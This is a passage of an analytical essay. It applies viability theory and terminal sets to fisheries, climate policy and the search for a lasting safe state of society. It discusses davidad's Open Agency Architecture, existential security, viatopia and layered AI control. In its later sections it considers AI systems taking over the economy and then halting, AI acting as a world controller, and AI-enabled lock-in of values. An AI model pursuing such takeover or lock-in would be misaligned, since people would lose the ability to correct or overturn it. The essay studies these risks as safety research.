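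For states outside the kernel, Béné and colleagues calculate the shortest total time the fishery must spend making losses. In some states this time is finite, because the fleet can cut its effort, wait for the stock to recover and return to profit. In others the stock falls below its minimum and the fishery closes for good. Fishermen who wait for losses before cutting back can end up in one of these latter states, even if their effort was moderate.

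A cost function alone would not protect the fish. Béné and colleagues cite Colin Clark's 1973 result that when a stock grows more slowly than the discount rate, the most profitable plan can be to catch every fish and invest the money elsewhere.

*Defining viable recovery paths toward sustainable fisheries* (Martinet, Thébaud and Doyen, 2007) later applied the approach to Norway lobster in the Bay of Biscay and compared the recommended recovery path with the stock's historical recovery. The comparison uses real data, but one recovery is not enough to confirm where the kernel's boundary lies. Martinet, De Lara and Thébaud added European hake, because trawlers that target the lobsters also catch young hake. Their model tracks the ages of both species and treats the number of young that join each stock as uncertain.

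A correct kernel is also of little use if nobody enforces the catch limits. Eisenack, Scheffran and Kropp (2005), in *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries*, tested management schemes against fixed limits. They note that control measures have often failed to improve fisheries, mainly because institutions failed (condition 5) and nobody knew the size of the stocks (condition 1).

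### Working back from a climate limit

The tolerable windows approach starts with climate changes that people consider acceptable and works backwards to the emissions that would keep the climate within them. In *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999), Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues used limits the German Advisory Council on Global Change proposed in 1995. Warming could not exceed 2 °C above the pre-industrial level or 0.2 °C per decade, and the permitted rate fell to zero as warming rose from 1 °C to 2 °C.

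The model's three state variables are total emissions so far, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and the global mean temperature. In the long run, 2 °C of warming corresponds to a concentration of 429 parts per million and total emissions of 1,975 billion tonnes of carbon. People had emitted 426 billion by 1995, which left about 1,550 billion.

Petschel-Held and colleagues also accepted a state at the end of their planning horizon only if the climate would then stay within the window with no further emissions. Zero emissions served as the backup plan, and the terminal set was the set of states from which that plan worked. The test made almost no difference in the range that interested them, so they left it out of later calculations.

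The first version of the model let emissions change instantly. The plan that allowed the largest total emissions released 125 billion tonnes at once, about 16 years' worth, and then followed the edge of the window. Petschel-Held and colleagues therefore limited changes in emissions to at most 2% a year. Emissions became a fourth state variable, because their current level now restricted future choices. The limit also removed the original backup plan, since cuts of 2% a year take about 35 years to halve emissions.

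Under this limit, if emissions kept growing as usual, the world could wait at most 15 years from 1995 before starting the transition to lasting cuts of 2% a year. Global emissions were still rising after 2010, so by this calculation the world missed the deadline. When Petschel-Held and colleagues lowered the permitted warming to 0.1 °C per decade, no emissions path met all the limits.

The model has no disturbances. Its designers calibrated it against more detailed climate models, but Petschel-Held and colleagues say they did not consider how to stay within the window by repeatedly measuring the climate and adjusting policy, which is how model predictive control works.

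### Applying MPC to a climate and economy model

Kellett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics*, applied MPC to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. DICE has nine state variables: two temperatures, three stores of carbon, capital, population, productivity and emissions per unit of output. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) counts only six as endogenous, because policy does not affect the last three. The two inputs are the share of output invested and the share of industrial emissions prevented. Each step lasts five years, and the objective is to maximize total discounted welfare.

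If nothing after the last step of a finite horizon counts, the best plan is to stop investing towards the end and use up the capital. Nordhaus's program prevents this by fixing the investment share over the last ten steps near its long-run value, which works much like a terminal constraint. The MPC version carries out only the first step of each plan, so the end of the plan matters less. Kellett and colleagues tried horizons of 50 to 300 years, and the results with longer horizons came close to a 600-year plan.

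With no limit on temperature, the model's best policy led to 3 to 4 °C of warming. Kellett and colleagues then added a limit and lowered it by trial and error. The lowest limit for which they found a plan was 2.36 °C. A limit of 2 °C was achievable with Nordhaus's 2013 parameters but not with the 2016 ones, although the equations had hardly changed. Scientists at the time considered 1.5 °C still possible, so the result may be due more to the parameters than to the climate.

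These results do not establish where the kernel lies. The problem has no terminal set, so finding a feasible plan does not prove that the limit can hold forever. The problem is also not convex, so the solver can miss a plan that exists.

Whether a plan exists also depends on how fast policy can change. With warming limited to 3 °C and emission cuts starting at 3%, Kellett and colleagues found a plan only if the share of emissions prevented could grow by at least 53% every five years, a pace that reaches 100% in about 45 years. At 53%, the plan stopped almost all investment for several years to shrink the economy and its emissions. Most governments would refuse to do this, and the plan was valid only because no constraint ruled it out.

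The simulations used the same model to plan and to represent the world, with no disturbances. Kellett and colleagues point out that MPC makes it easy to use a different model for each, and they compare the method with the European Union's 2015 call to revisit emission targets every five years.

### States that need management forever

A fishery at 0.3 is in the kernel, but only if someone limits the catch every year. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, separate such states from those that need no help. They divide the kernel into four kinds of region:

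- In a shelter, the system stays within the limits forever without management.
- In a glade, management can bring the system to a shelter without breaking a limit on the way.
- In a lake, management can keep the system within the limits forever, but it can reach a shelter only by breaking a limit for a time.
- In a backwater, management can keep the system within the limits forever, but it can never reach a shelter.

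From any state outside these regions, the system will eventually break a limit. The worst states are trenches, from which the system can never return to the permitted region.

One of their examples uses a model that economists built to explain how the population of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) rose and fell. The two state variables are the number of people and the size of the forest they live on. The population must stay above a minimum, and the forest must stay large enough to prevent a rapid fall in population. Management can change how much each person harvests. The table gives the model's long-run populations for three sets of parameters.

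| Setting | Without management | With management | Minimum population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large forest | 4,792 | not needed | 1,000 | reaches a shelter |
| Small forest | 1,094 | 1,590 | 1,200 | needs management forever |
| Small forest, stricter limits | 1,094 | 1,578 | 4,000 | cannot stay safe |

The minimum of 4,000 people in the last row is impossible because the small forest cannot grow back fast enough. In each unit of time, the forest grows back by at most 60 units, and a steady population needs 0.0375 units per person. The island can therefore never support more than 1,600 people indefinitely, whatever the harvesting policy. A catch of 0.11 in the fishery is impossible for the same reason.

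Heitzig and colleagues chose their examples for simplicity rather than realism. Their definitions require that a vanishingly small disturbance cannot push the system out of a safe region, which is weaker than robust invariance.

In a lake, a system can either be managed within its limits forever or break them briefly to reach a state that needs no management. A controller with a terminal set never breaks a limit deliberately, so it rules out the second option and manages the system forever. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid change to carbon-free energy could pose this choice if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off.

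### Computing the regions for a small world model

*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) computes these regions for a model that tracks the extra carbon in the air since pre-industrial times, world economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. Acceptable states had at most 345 billion tonnes of extra carbon, or about 450 parts per million, and output of at least $40 trillion a year, roughly the level in 2000. Governments could halve the economy's basic growth rate, make renewable energy cheaper relative to fossil fuels, or do both.

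The model has a shelter, where people already know enough about renewable energy for it to replace fossil fuels without further help. It also has a backwater, where the available policies are too weak to end fossil fuel use but slower growth can keep emissions within the limit.

In the model, this backwater is narrow because a lasting fossil-fuelled economy has to keep the extra carbon in the air between about 290 billion tonnes and the limit of 345 billion. Natural processes remove a fiftieth of the extra carbon each year, and the economy emits a billion tonnes for every $6.9 trillion of output. At the minimum output, emissions and removal balance at about 290 billion tonnes. Without management, the economy would settle at 350 billion, just over the limit.

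Kittel and colleagues used a grid and worked backwards from all the permitted states, as in the earlier calculation that approached the kernel from outside. Their approximate kernel can therefore include states that do not belong to the real one. A finer grid reduces this error but requires more computation. They estimated the model's parameters from real data, but that does not show whether the predicted regions are right.

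*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (Gazeau, 2026) defines the planet's carrying capacity by requiring that the planet's path end in the viability kernel, which makes the kernel a terminal set. The basic model has three state variables, for resources, waste and human activity, and no random disturbances. Gazeau has not yet calibrated it to the Earth.

The model shows how a simple estimate of the time left can mislead. In Gazeau's numerical example, each unit of activity produces one unit of waste, natural and human processes can remove at most 10, and growth stops when waste reaches 8. Suppose activity stays at 12 and there is no waste at first. Dividing 8 by the excess of 2 gives a reserve of 4 time units. But removal reaches full speed only when there is a lot of waste, so the exact formula gives about 1.05. Gazeau presents the simple figure as an upper bound, and anyone who treated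 it as a forecast would expect almost four times as long as they had.

The models differ mainly in their size and limits.

| Model | State variables | Limits | Disturbances | Test against later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery with changing effort | 2 | stock, effort, profit | none | none |
| Tolerable windows | 3 or 4 | warming, its rate, speed of emission changes | none | none |
| DICE with MPC | 9 | warming, speed of emission cuts | none in the simulations | none |
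| Population and forest | 2 | population, forest | vanishingly small | none |
| Carbon, output and renewable energy | 3 | carbon, output | none | none |

### When a parameter is wrong

For a fishery with growth rate r and minimum catch h, the smallest safe stock is

(1 − √(1 − 4h/r))/2,

or 0.2 if the formula gives less. If 4h is greater than r, no stock is safe. The table shows how the boundary moves.

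| Growth rate | Minimum catch 0.07 | Minimum catch 0.08 | Minimum catch 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.287 |
| 0.40 | 0.226 | 0.276 | 0.342 |
| 0.36 | 0.264 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.32 | 0.323 | 0.500 | none |

With a minimum catch of 0.08, a growth rate 10% lower than expected raises the smallest safe stock from 0.276 to 0.333. A growth rate 20% lower raises it to 0.5, and at any lower growth rate the kernel is empty. The smallest safe stock changes fastest when the community takes nearly as much as the stock can replace, which is where an efficient fishery would operate.

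Suppose the stock is 0.3 and a manager believes the growth rate is 0.40 when it is really 0.36. With the minimum catch, the manager expects a stock of 0.304 after a year, but the actual stock is 0.296. The difference is less than 3% of the stock, and a survey could easily miss it. The stock then falls every year and drops below the limit in year 11, even though the manager calculated the kernel correctly for a growth rate of 0.40.

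A cautious manager who knew only that the growth rate was between 0.36 and 0.44 would use 0.333 as the boundary. If disease could also reduce the stock by up to 0.01 in a bad year, the manager would need a further margin. The effect would be the same as raising the minimum catch to 0.09, and the boundary at a growth rate of 0.36 would rise to 0.5.

The climate calculation is also sensitive to how much long-run warming each doubling of carbon dioxide causes. The parameters that Petschel-Held and colleagues used imply about 3.5 °C, and their equations then allow a further 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon after 1995. They would allow 2,000 billion tonnes if the true figure were 3 °C, and about 1,060 billion if it were 4.5 °C.

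More data may not settle such questions in time. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* warns that future climate and economic data could fall outside the historical range. A parameter that fits past data may then be wrong for the conditions the safety argument has to cover.

### Who sets the limits

The mathematics can establish whether a set of limits is compatible, but people have to choose the limits. The German council derived its 2 °C limit from the warmest period between recent ice ages, plus a margin of half a degree. It based the limit of 0.2 °C per decade on a judgement that a country could bear climate damage of at most 4 to 5% of national income. The council compared this with West Germany's annual transfers to the East, which had strained the country's finances. Petschel-Held and colleagues stress that such choices are not a task for science alone.

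The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, described in its third assessment how this could work in practice. Different groups in society would state how much climate change they would accept in their own region and how much they would pay to reduce it. The IPCC also noted that the results "depend strongly on the constraints and model sensitivities".

Small changes to a limit can determine whether a safe region exists. Kittel and colleagues based their carbon limit on 450 parts per million, the upper end of the zone of uncertainty above a published planetary boundary of 350. At 350, the limit on extra carbon would be about 135 billion tonnes. A steady fossil-fuelled economy could then produce only about $19 trillion a year, less than half the required minimum, so the backwater would disappear. The world would also already be outside the permitted states, since Kittel and colleagues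 put the extra carbon at about 240 billion tonnes.

When the limits conflict, someone has to compromise. In the fishery that needs a catch of 0.11, the community could accept 0.10, which would be safe from any stock of at least 0.5 but would leave no margin for a bad year. A catch of 0.09 would leave some margin but provide less food. Lowering the limit on the stock would require no sacrifice today, but it would not make a catch of 0.11 sustainable.

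## Trying to define a terminal set for a whole society

A terminal set for a whole society would be a set of world states within which people could remain indefinitely without a catastrophe. Researchers were able to compute such sets for fisheries and climate policy because they described each system with a handful of numbers. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed broader candidates that would protect human survival. Their proposals describe what a safe society might be like, but none yet gives a test that anyone could apply to the real world.

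### Features of a safe future

An AI system that acted on the whole world would need a safety specification that ruled out catastrophe everywhere. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 draft by davidad (Dalrymple's online name), suggests a way to keep that specification short. Its deontic sufficiency hypothesis is about finite trajectories, the paths that a world model predicts over a limited time. Each trajectory is scored on several features, where zero is best and a negative score means that something has gone wrong. The hypothesis is that there are features which people can understand, which technology within reach of science could very probably keep at zero, and which together imply that existential safety is very likely if every score is near zero. Existential safety means that people avoid extinction and other permanent disasters on that scale.

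For the car, one feature could be the smallest gap on the path, or zero if that gap is positive. The three-step plan from 25 metres scores zero, yet the car crashes afterwards. Another feature could subtract v(v + 2)/4, the gap the car needs at speed v, from the final gap. The plan ends with a gap of 1 metre at a speed of 4, where the car needs 6 metres, so it scores −5. The hypothesis allows a terminal set, as a feature of the last state, but does not provide one. Anyone who expects features of a finite path to ensure lasting safety needs an equivalent of the final-gap test for the whole world.

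In the draft, Davidad aims to end the current period of acute risk, not to guarantee safety forever. As a stopgap, Davidad suggests limiting the AI's top-level plan to some number of decades while people work on a more ambitious solution. This limit makes the specification easier to write, but people must still be able to carry on safely from the situation the plan leaves them in.

The proposed features describe the protection of boundaries, such as a person's skin. Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant have tried to formalize such boundaries. A standard mathematical tool for doing so is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Anyone who knows the blanket's variables learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A rule against crossing people's boundaries would cover violence and pandemics without anyone having to define a good life,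 but it would not cover most cancers, which develop inside the boundary.

A specification that only protects boundaries is not enough. Suppose AI systems take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop working. People would starve even though the systems had crossed nobody's boundary. Davidad also wants the specification to guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. That would count the stoppage as a failure, but only on a trajectory that continues past it. A trajectory that ends the day before would pass with a score of zero, just as the ambulance service with 40 dispatchers passed its nightly check. The specification would therefore also need a feature of the last state that measures whether people could still run the economy themselves, which is much harder to define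 than a boundary.

The draft also depends on other hypotheses, including that people can build an adequate world model and that a verifier can check plans against it. Davidad argues that if any hypothesis is false, this will become clear before deployment, so the plan will fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for the world model and the verifier, because nothing can be deployed without them, but less convincing for the list of features, because a verifier will approve a plan that causes a harm missing from the list. As a partial remedy, the draft includes AI services that search for futures that satisfy the list but people would strongly disapprove of, though people would still have to recognize the harm when they saw it.

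According to a note added in 2024, the Safeguarded AI thesis has made the draft largely outdated. That programme started with narrow domains such as electricity grids, so its results would provide little evidence about whether the hypothesis holds for the whole world.

### Existential security and sustainable trajectories

The philosopher Toby Ord, who introduced the term "existential security" in *The Precipice*, defines it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The book covers extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. *What is existential security*, an essay on the book, restates the idea as a state in which the total risk over all future time is low.

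Let R(x) be the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, given that the world is now in state x and people follow some fixed way of responding to events. Under this definition, existential security is the set of states where R(x) is below a chosen limit, such as 10%.

R has all the properties of the certificates used to bound the risk of stochastic systems. But a certificate is useful because a designer can check it without already knowing the risk, and checking R would require knowing the probability it is supposed to bound.

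The set is not invariant either, because bad luck can raise R. If R starts at 10%, Ville's inequality allows up to a 50% chance that it will ever reach 20%. A society could therefore enter the set and later leave it without anyone making a mistake.

Ord treats the total risk as a budget for the whole future. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would survive another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be just over 90%. The table adds other cases, including one where the risk starts at 20%, which is close to some published estimates for this century.

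| Risk in the first century | Reduction each century | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 0 |
| 1% | one hundredth | 37% |
| 1% | one tenth | 90% |
| 20% | one tenth | 12% |
| 20% | one half | 65% |

Ord argues that the risk could keep falling without ever-increasing effort, because better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers keep helping for many centuries. Technology might also reach a ceiling, after which no new kinds of danger appear. These are reasons for hope, but they do not establish how fast the risk would fall, which is the only difference between the second and third rows of the table.

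A constant risk would be acceptable if the future had an end. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, which would add up to about 1% if the future lasted a trillion years.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, argued in 2013 that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state. The car at 30 metres and speed 10, for example, can't stay in that state, but it is on a path that ends with it safely parked. Likewise, a society that depends on a dangerous technology might be safe only if it keeps developing better defences.

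Bostrom's contrast gives a direction, but anyone who wants a guarantee still needs a set and has to work out where the trajectory leads. If a trajectory stays within the constraints forever, its states form a control-invariant set, because a permitted action leads from each state to the next. With disturbances, a single path is not enough, and people would need a tube of paths and a way back into it.

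### Viatopia as a place to stop and think

The philosopher William MacAskill offers another candidate in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Viatopia is a society that has not reached its final form but is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. MacAskill compares such a society to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before they know where they are going.

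MacAskill rejects two alternatives. One is to design an ideal society and aim for it, which he thinks has a terrible record because later generations usually find earlier utopias repellent. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to set priorities when superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) creates many huge problems at once.

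MacAskill gives a provisional list of what viatopia might include. Some items are useful whatever people want, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. Others help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, reflecting on values, and having institutions that nobody can easily overturn. He does not specify how much of each a society would need.

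The table compares the candidates with the six conditions for an indefinite guarantee.

| Candidate | What it names | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic sufficiency | the hope that a short list of features can describe a safe set | a form for the constraints (condition 2) |
| Existential security | a set, defined by a risk that nobody can calculate | a limit on total risk |
| Sustainable trajectory | a direction | a reason not to insist on a fixed state |
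| Viatopia | a direction, with a provisional list | draft constraints (condition 2) |

Davidad's world model would supply conditions 1 and 3 if people managed to build it. The deontic hypothesis also assumes that an AI system can keep the features near zero, which would cover part of conditions 4 to 6. Nobody has shown this for a whole society, and several obstacles remain.

### When new kinds of thing appear

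Condition 1 requires the same list of quantities to describe the system at every step. Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2012 that no such list exists for the evolution of life, because organisms keep creating new ways of living that nobody could have specified beforehand. Technology creates the same difficulty for a model of society. A model written in 1900 would have had no variable for stocks of enriched uranium or the number of networked computers.

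The best reply is that a model can be safe without being complete. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a sound model may bound one quantity and leave others unspecified. For example, it can give an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value.

As a simple example, let z be a country's food reserve, measured in months of normal consumption. Strict rationing can reduce a year's consumption from 12 months' worth to 9. If every harvest provides at least 9, rationing can always stop the reserve from falling. The states with z ≥ 0 then form a robust control-invariant set, regardless of how crops, machines or governments change.

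Now suppose a new crop disease can reduce the harvest to 8 months' worth every year. Even under strict rationing, the reserve falls by one month's worth each year, so any reserve eventually runs out. The model needed a minimum harvest that no disease could reduce further, though it did not need a variable for the disease itself.

This approach therefore works best for quantities that physical law bounds, such as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. No comparable law limits how deadly a weapon can be or how well a machine can manipulate people.

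Ammann's example of a useful abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. A simplified model with three extra springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The model's error had no certified limit, but a monitor could detect a discrepancy and switch to a backup controller. The robot can lose a point and keep playing, but a society's backup would have to work the first time, against a problem its model had left out.

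### Inventions without a known bound

Condition 3 requires a bound on every disturbance, including other people's inventions. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some level of technology would, by default, almost certainly devastate civilization. If an invention that destructive could arrive in any year and no available action could contain it, no robust control-invariant set exists, just as none existed for the parked car that could slide on ice. Bostrom's remedy, according to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, is to give states more capacity and global reach, including surveillance, so they can prevent the invention. That would strengthen the controller but create a new danger if the wrong people ran it.

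The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where things outside the designers' experience can turn up. A proof would require the system to reliably recognize anything new, and Dietterich writes in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

One experiment trained an image-recognition network on six kinds of object and then showed it four new kinds. Many of the new images fell within the network's clusters of familiar ones, so they could not be identified as new from its learned features. Dietterich expects networks trained on much broader data to do better, because their features can describe more of the world. Broader training would reduce the problem but would not provide the missing guarantee.

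A safety record can also hide near misses. In one of Dietterich's examples, a car passes a pedestrian with the required 2 metres to spare, but only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way. The car's log contains no sign of a problem. Detecting the near miss requires a causal model of what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Similarly, a society might avoid a war because one officer disobeyed an order, and then record the year as peaceful.

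One answer to Dietterich is to prove only that a particular AI system does not itself cause a catastrophe. A footnote in davidad's draft takes this approach for an initial period while the AI builds infrastructure across the planet. Only the difference that the AI's own actions make to the features would count. Legal safety for self-driving cars similarly ignores accidents that other drivers cause by breaking the rules. Requiring such a proof is reasonable for approving one system, but a disaster could still happen even if every system met the requirement.

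The other answer is to limit the risk from unknown inventions instead of excluding it. A small constant limit is not enough for an indefinite guarantee, as Tkachev and Abate's result about random jumps showed. The risk has to keep falling or be too low to matter over the period people care about.

### How low the risk would have to be

Bostrom estimated the value of reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, using a scenario in which people live on Earth for another billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that this small change in total risk requires an enormous change in the risk per century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so with a constant risk r per century, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r) to the power of ten million.

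| Chance of lasting a billion years | Highest constant risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 540,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 14 million |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 95 million |

Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). If the risk this century is 20%, it would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. For an even chance, it would have to fall by a factor of nearly 3 million.

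Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* models a temporary period of danger in which people face a 20% risk of extinction per century for N centuries. If they survive, the risk drops to a lower level and stays there. The paper calculates how much it is worth to reduce this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in centuries of human life at today's value. The table adds the chance of surviving the dangerous period.

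| Dangerous period (centuries) | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% | Value if later risk is 0.1% | Value if later risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk today is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. In control theory terms, the dangerous period is the time it takes to reach the terminal set, and the later risk is the chance per century of leaving it. A later risk of 1% would be a twentyfold improvement, but humanity would then survive only about another 100 centuries on average.

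Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes. People usually think today's risk is high because technology has become more destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful, so anyone who expects lasting safety has to justify that expectation. The argument does not prove that lasting safety is impossible.

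*High risk, low reward* examines several reasons why the risk might fall anyway and finds them too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. But if a country with 5% of the world's population became part of a single worldwide actor, the number of people it acted for would grow only twentyfold, and for India or China less than sevenfold. Even if the risk fell in proportion, a twentyfold increase would only reduce it from 20% to 1%. Voters might well reject a government that was much more patient than they were. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad considers this unlikely to reduce the risk fast enough.

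Thorstad sets aside the possibility most relevant to guaranteed-safe AI, which is that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single body that can manage the risks. He explains that this raises too many questions about AI to settle in the same paper.

Matthew Rendall takes up that possibility in *Extinction risk and longtermism* and objects to modelling the danger as a constant rate. People face some risks, such as nuclear war, continuously, but they may face others, such as the arrival of superintelligence, only once. Some dangers may also not exist, for instance if superintelligence is impossible. And a benign superintelligence with lasting dominance or the settlement of space might neutralize the other risks.

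Uncertainty about the rate also affects the estimated chance of survival. The Stern Review, a British review of climate economics, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which leaves less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true figure is at least ten times lower, and at 0.01% per year the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the annual risks instead would give only 0.4%. Over long periods, the average chance of survival depends mostly on the lowest plausible rate.

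Rendall concludes that it is reasonable to put the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and told a reader who asked that the figure was a subjective judgement. If the figure is roughly right, Thorstad's case against investing in long-term safety is much weaker, since a 5% chance of a very long future is worth a great deal. It does not help someone who needs a guarantee, because a 5% chance that a terminal set exists and that people will reach it leaves a 95% chance that they won't. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, also suspects that humanity will not survive in the long run without "a real game-changer", given how quickly new risks seem to appear.

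### Many controllers and conflicting limits

Condition 5 requires a known action that keeps the system in the terminal set, and someone has to carry it out. Dietterich, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem in which the controller consists of government regulators, elected officials, and the organizations that build and run the system. The disturbances include budget cuts, staff reductions and surprises from outside, and systems tend to drift towards the edge of safety. The people responsible for keeping society inside the set are therefore part of the system's state, and their ability to keep it there can decline.

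A safe set can disappear when several controllers share a system. Suppose two countries share the fishery from the earlier example, which can replace at most 0.1 of its maximum stock each year, and each needs a catch of at least 0.04. If both take only that much, any stock of at least 0.276 is safe. If one country has to allow for the other taking up to 0.08, the total could reach 0.12 and no stock is safe. A treaty that limits the other country to 0.05 lowers the worst-case total to 0.09, and stocks of at least 0.342 become safe again. The treaty shrinks the disturbance, so the guarantee lasts only as long as the other country obeys the treaty.

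A more drastic solution is to create the single controller that society lacks. Dalrymple suggested in 2022 that an AI system might act as a night watchman, guaranteeing everyone's basic security and otherwise leaving them alone. But if the system malfunctioned, nothing else would be strong enough to correct it.

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) applies control theory to AI without assuming a single controller. It divides AI control into ten layers, from physical hardware to society, and proposes that the controls at each layer should guarantee certain behaviour to the layer above. A worked example models training as a linear system with random noise, where the goal is to keep a measure of the model's output, such as a toxicity score, close to a target. Perrier writes that at the upper layers, control theory has to work together with economic incentives and rules for collective choice. The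 example uses a known equation for how training changes the model, but no comparable equation exists for how a regulator changes a society. Gazeau's small, uncalibrated model of the Earth comes closer to a formal terminal set.

People also disagree about the constraints, and limits that can be met separately can be impossible to meet together. If conservationists want the fish stock to stay above 0.75, people can achieve this by not fishing. If the community wants an annual catch of 0.08, any stock of at least 0.276 can sustain it. But a stock of 0.75 grows by only 0.075 a year, so a catch of 0.08 gradually reduces it to 0.724, and no starting stock can satisfy both groups forever.

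A thin specification might avoid many of these conflicts, since nearly everyone wants to rule out human extinction even if they agree on little else. For the remaining disagreements, davidad proposes a bargaining procedure that weighs how good each plan is for each group, followed by a collective decision on whether to deploy the chosen plan. Ammann adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that groups that distrust each other could check the resulting proofs independently. These checks can only establish that a plan meets the agreed limits, not what those limits should be, and people who lose the vote may have good reason to resist.

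### A safe set that nobody should want

The proof of recursive feasibility works for any control-invariant set within the constraints, including one that is terrible to live in. If the constraints mention only survival, a worldwide dictatorship that prevented every dangerous invention could satisfy them forever. In their work on lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make such permanence possible, because AI-run institutions could preserve almost any set of values and pursue it competently for millions of years or more. Past dictatorships ended partly because rulers died and their successors wanted other things, but an AI system could avoid both problems by being copied.

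Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against treating existential risk reduction as the only goal, because people can influence the long-term future in many other ways. Focusing only on risk would make sense if likely futures divided sharply into two groups by value. But if many safe futures are mediocre, it matters which safe set people end up in.

Davidad proposes to prevent lock-in by limiting how far ahead the AI optimizes, and the draft expresses confidence that an AI with such a limit would perform well without locking anything in. The limit removes one motive for lock-in, since an AI with a 30-year goal gains nothing from controlling the world in year 31. But the AI could still cause lock-in as a side effect, for example by building a surveillance system in year 10 that a government then keeps. Its actions can have effects beyond the time limit, just as software published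 by an AI agent can remain in use after the agent shuts down.

A better answer is to define the set partly by the options it keeps open. The specification would require that from every state in the set, people can stay safe and can still reach a range of different futures. A dictatorship that nobody could end would then fall outside the set, however safe it was. This is close to what MacAskill wants from viatopia.

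Using one option can destroy the others. Suppose a traveller stands at a fork where each road leads to a different town and neither road has a way back. The traveller can keep both options open only by never visiting either town. If a society had to preserve every option permanently, it could never make an irreversible choice, even a good one that almost everyone supported.

Forethought's essay avoids this by treating viatopia as a waystation that people will eventually leave. People must be able to stay there as long as they need, so it has to be control-invariant, but they must also be able to move to another safe set once they have carefully decided where to go. The essay's list also calls for institutions that are hard to overturn. Such institutions could protect careful reflection from a coup, or they could protect a bad consensus from reformers. The specification would have to distinguish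 between these cases, which would require some account of what a good reason for change is.
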